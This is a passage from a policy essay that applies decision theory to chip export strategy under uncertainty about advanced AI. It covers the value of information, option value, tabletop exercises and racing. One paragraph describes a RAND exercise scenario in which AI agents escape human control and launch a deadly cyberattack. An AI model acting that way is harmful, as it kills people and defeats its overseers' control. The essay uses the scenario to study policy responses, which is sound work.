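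No real source is perfect. If the prior probability of a superweapon is 40%, an intelligence assessment that is right 80% of the time in each world will report a superweapon in 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of cases. Those reports will be correct 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73% of the time.

| Assessment | How often | Chance of a superweapon world, given the assessment | Best strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
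| "Superweapon" | 44% | 73% | Compute denial | 69.1 |
| "General-purpose technology" | 56% | 14% | Open diffusion | 78.6 |

A government that follows the assessment can expect 0.44 × 69.1 + 0.56 × 78.6 = 74.4 points. This is a gain of 5.4 points over conditional access without the assessment, less than a third of the gain from certainty.

A less accurate assessment may have no value, because information helps only if it can change the choice. Open diffusion becomes the best strategy when the odds of a superweapon world fall below 3 to 10. The odds start at 4 to 6, and a reassuring report from a source with accuracy a multiplies them by (1 − a)/a, so the report changes the decision only if a is above about 69%. An alarming report makes denial the best strategy only if the source is right more than 72% of the time. If the source is right two times in three, the government should keep conditional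 access whichever report it receives.

Some useful facts are much easier to learn than the future of AI, such as whether conditional access works as designed or leaks. Suppose officials think the two outcomes are equally likely. Conditional access then has an expected payoff of 60, just ahead of open diffusion. An audit that settled the question would let them keep conditional access if it works, for a payoff of 69, and switch to open diffusion if it leaks, for 58. The expected payoff with the audit is 63.5, so the audit is worth 3.5 points.

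### When one choice cannot be undone

Waiting for information is worth more when one of the available actions is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both published in 1974, set out the reasoning. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who keeps the forest this year can still cut it down next year, but can't get it back once it is cut. If next year may bring better evidence of what the forest is worth, keeping it has an extra benefit, called option value, that a comparison of average values misses.

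Delaying a commitment gains nothing if further information can't resolve the ignorance, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains. Irreversibility also doesn't rule an action out. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that it only reduces the benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

The government that has only denial and open diffusion can do better if it will know in a year which world it is in. Chips shipped under open diffusion can't be recalled, so starting there still yields 10 points in the superweapon world and 58 on average. If the government starts with denial, it keeps its 80 points in the superweapon world and can open up later in the general-purpose world. Assuming the lost year of sales cuts the general-purpose payoff from 90 to 80, denying first is worth 80 on average. That is 22 points more than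 open diffusion, which was ahead by 2 in the ordinary comparison. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value can't exceed the value of information in an all-or-nothing choice like this one. Here the option value is 22 and the value of information is 28.

The effects of denial, such as lost partners and a rival's new chip industry, may be just as hard to reverse as those of diffusion, which would weaken the apparent case for denying first. Suppose opening up late is worth only 50 points in the general-purpose technology world. Suppose also that diffusion consists mostly of rented computing, so a late cutoff leaves the government with 30 points in the superweapon world instead of 10. Denying first is now worth 62 points, and diffusing first 66.

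Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies this problem in climate policy. A government can emit less now, in case the damage turns out to be permanent, or spend less on pollution controls now, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. Each choice protects one option and gives up the other. The same is true of chips, so option value favors whichever starting policy would let a government recover more later, which has to be estimated case by case.

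Conditional access can be a good place to start for this reason. If a government that begins there can later switch to denial for 75 points or to open diffusion for 85, its expected score is 81, compared with 69 if it never learns anything. That gain depends on being able to switch. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, includes a warning that also applies to governments: a staged decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful choice at the end. A license that expires in six months gives a government that right, but a promise to review the policy next year doesn't if the chips have shipped and the buyers have gained political allies by then.

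### Facts that could change the choice

OpenAI's interviews with national security leaders led to a list of technical questions that AI companies could help answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) groups these questions by how AI could affect relations between states. The right-hand column below applies some of them to chip policy.

| Area | Question | What the answer would change |
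|---|---|---|
| Military force | When and how will AI speed up science with military uses? | How bad it would be to fall behind |
| National resources | Would a country with ten times its adversary's computing power make discoveries decisively faster? | How much denial achieves |
| National resources | How much computing power does it take to reach important thresholds? | How long a government can wait |
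| Awareness of rivals | Can AI make major discoveries in a data center that outsiders can barely observe? | How much warning to expect |

The questions about computing power come closest to distinguishing the two worlds. Pruet and colleagues describe one case in which capabilities improve gradually as resources grow and another in which they jump. Their example of a jump comes from military planning, where some traps look attractive until several moves later. If a trap closes on the eighth move, a planner that looks only seven moves ahead would miss it, so a small increase in computing power that allows one more move of lookahead could make a large difference. They also allow for a mixture of the two worlds, which they call "spiky" AI.

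An estimate of the computing power required for advanced AI would give governments a timetable, because the growth of computing is easier to predict than scientific discovery. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if human-level AI requires a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, a run of that size is about five years away, but it is hard to know whether 2,500 is the right number.

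The experts that governments hear from disagree widely about AI's effect on military science. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow science down if better predictions keep researchers attached to flawed theories. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how AI affects the pace of research and urgently called for large studies. Such studies would be worth funding. If a point in the payoff table is worth $1 billion, an assessment that is right 80% of the time is worth up to $5.4 billion. A careful comparison of laboratories with and without the best models should cost far less, though it might not be that accurate.

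Pruet and colleagues also propose two measures for governments to track. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce useful AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is running.

The measures belong together because a large stock of chips is of little help in a crisis if nobody can redirect it. If one country has 10 units of computing power but needs six months to mobilize it, and its rival has 3 units and needs two weeks, the rival will have done more total work for the first eight months. The United States might do worse in such a comparison than its 75% share of the world's AI computing suggests, because most of its chips belong to private companies with paying customers.

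The two measures would show how well each side could exploit a decisive threshold, and so how much a given sale of chips matters, but not whether such a threshold exists. The government could also compile them fairly cheaply at home by requiring cloud companies to report the data.

### Rehearsing the decision

One expert in OpenAI's interviews said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Officials may have read that AI could upset the military balance without thinking through how they would respond. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are meant to make them do so.

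*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the exercise. Ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, with a facilitator as national security advisor. They need no preparation, and the exercise lasts two hours. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like the present. In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports and debate what to recommend. The crisis then changes direction, usually for the worse, and they debate again before reviewing their earlier advice. Analysts later search the notes for the judgments on which the advice depended, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wanted someone to have written.

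RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to its researcher Rich Girven, and its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number in the hundreds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

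In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and players don't learn until a week later in the scenario that AI agents were responsible. Before then, players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and deter a move against Taiwan. If AI agents had escaped human control, players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so their advice depended on knowing who was responsible. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

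The Two Moonshots scenario is closer to the choice between denial and diffusion. In it, China begins a $200 billion program to reach human-level AI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built such a system and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who worried most about falling behind favored countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

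A similar disagreement came up among the 119 participants in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological weapons. This is nearly the same question as whether advanced AI is a general-purpose technology or a superweapon, limited to one field.

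Exercises like these are a good, inexpensive way to find out which facts would change a decision and are therefore worth obtaining. But they are not evidence of how likely the events are, because RAND made up the events. The scenario also shapes the findings. For example, players who don't know who attacked them will ask for better attribution. Everyone in Robot Insurgency played on the American side, so it can't show how Beijing would respond. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in its four runs, and current or former officials filled the other 17.

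Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players the ability to attribute the attack quickly. RAND could then test almost directly what that information is worth, by checking whether groups with the ability give different and better advice than groups without it. It could do the same for chip policy by giving half the groups a reliable estimate of how many exported chips leak.

Practice may not make anyone more certain. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the people who run Intelligence Rising, a longer role-playing game about AI competition, say the experience only made the uncertainty more visceral for them and that they swing between optimism and pessimism.

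### Late, hidden and staged evidence

Sullivan and Feldman's advice to track signals and revise the policy works only if the signals arrive in time, and they may not. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that lawmakers and experts who met to discuss the risks of human-level AI did not expect these risks to depend on a single technological milestone. Pruet and colleagues point out that studying models after companies have built them gives little warning, and that a small data center could produce a decisive discovery without outsiders noticing.

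Evidence that can arrive late is worth less than it may seem. Suppose an alarm never sounds falsely but comes too late half the time in a superweapon world. When it sounds in time, which happens in 20% of all cases, the government switches from conditional access to denial and gains 20 points. When it stays silent, the chance of a superweapon world is still 25%, which is too high for open diffusion. The alarm is therefore worth 4 points, compared with 17 for perfect information. Most of the difference arises because the alarm's silence never gives the government enough confidence to switch to open diffusion.

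A rival can also interfere with the evidence. A country that wants to keep buying chips has reason to hide its best results, and one that wants to deter an attack or win concessions has reason to exaggerate them. Suppose a rival suppresses half of the true alarms from the assessment that was right 80% of the time. If the government knows this, the assessment is worthless, because neither result moves the odds enough to change the policy. If the government doesn't know and keeps trusting the assessment, its expected payoff falls to 63.2, almost 6 points lower than without the assessment. Physical evidence such as power consumption and chip shipments is harder to fake than a benchmark score or a speech, though it shows little about what the chips are doing.

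The government is still following some policy while it waits. Chips either ship or don't, partners sign contracts with someone, and the rival keeps working. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule for companies: commit when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. By this rule, a government that starts from conditional access should give up at most 5.4 points for the delay needed to get the 80% assessment. Competition often raises the cost of delay, and *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) allows for cases in which a company must move early to preempt rivals. Pruet and colleagues worry that uncertainty about AI has already led governments to put off expensive preparations, creating a period of "false stability" in which nothing seems wrong.

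### Learning by going faster

One response to the danger of uncertainty is to shorten the uncertain period by developing AI faster. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives. States can't observe one another's progress because it consists of code and data rather than missiles that satellites can count. When a state can't tell whether a rival's project is defensive, it assumes the worst and responds, and the rival does the same. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Once developed, the AI could also help leaders foresee how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would be less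 likely to misread each other.

Kreps doesn't quantify her argument, but if ambiguity brings a 1% chance of a major war each year, the chance is 18% over 20 years and 5% over five. Shortening the wait from 20 years to five is then worthwhile if it adds less than about 13 percentage points of other risk. But if rushing raises the yearly risk to 4%, the five years are as dangerous as the 20 would have been. Speeding up also helps less if the wait is already short. Kreps assumed in 2025 that human-level AI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is three years away, the total risk from waiting is only 3%.

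Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because companies in a hurry cut corners. He notes that outside testing of new models could once take months but had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did.

A deeper objection is that racing gets the information by running the risk. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that a separate study can provide and information that comes only from going ahead with the project. An oil company, for example, can't be sure what lies under the seabed off California until it drills. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some drilling, but add that it matters how much drilling is needed to find out. One exploratory well does limited harm. But if AI has a decisive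 threshold, crossing it may be the only conclusive test, and by then somebody has the superweapon or has lost control of it. The test is safe only if AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, in which case the uncertainty was never so dangerous.

More certainty might not calm states, either. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states that are confident superintelligence is possible have more reason to race. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure that racing could succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI revolution could make the balance of power more uncertain and leave states afraid that rivals will overtake them. Showing that human-level AI is possible would raise the more alarming question of who will control it.

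Kreps's case is stronger on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can see some of one another's progress through published evaluations, the size of training runs and similar signs, and she admits that disclosing more than a rival may put a state at a disadvantage. That visibility would provide much of the benefit she describes at any speed, and without it, going faster would only increase the ambiguity. She recommends hardware audits, compute tracking and energy-use records, which are separate studies in Fisher and Hanemann's sense because they produce information without requiring anyone to build the next model sooner. They can't reveal a threshold that no model has reached, so a government that uses them still needs a policy for the case where no warning comes.
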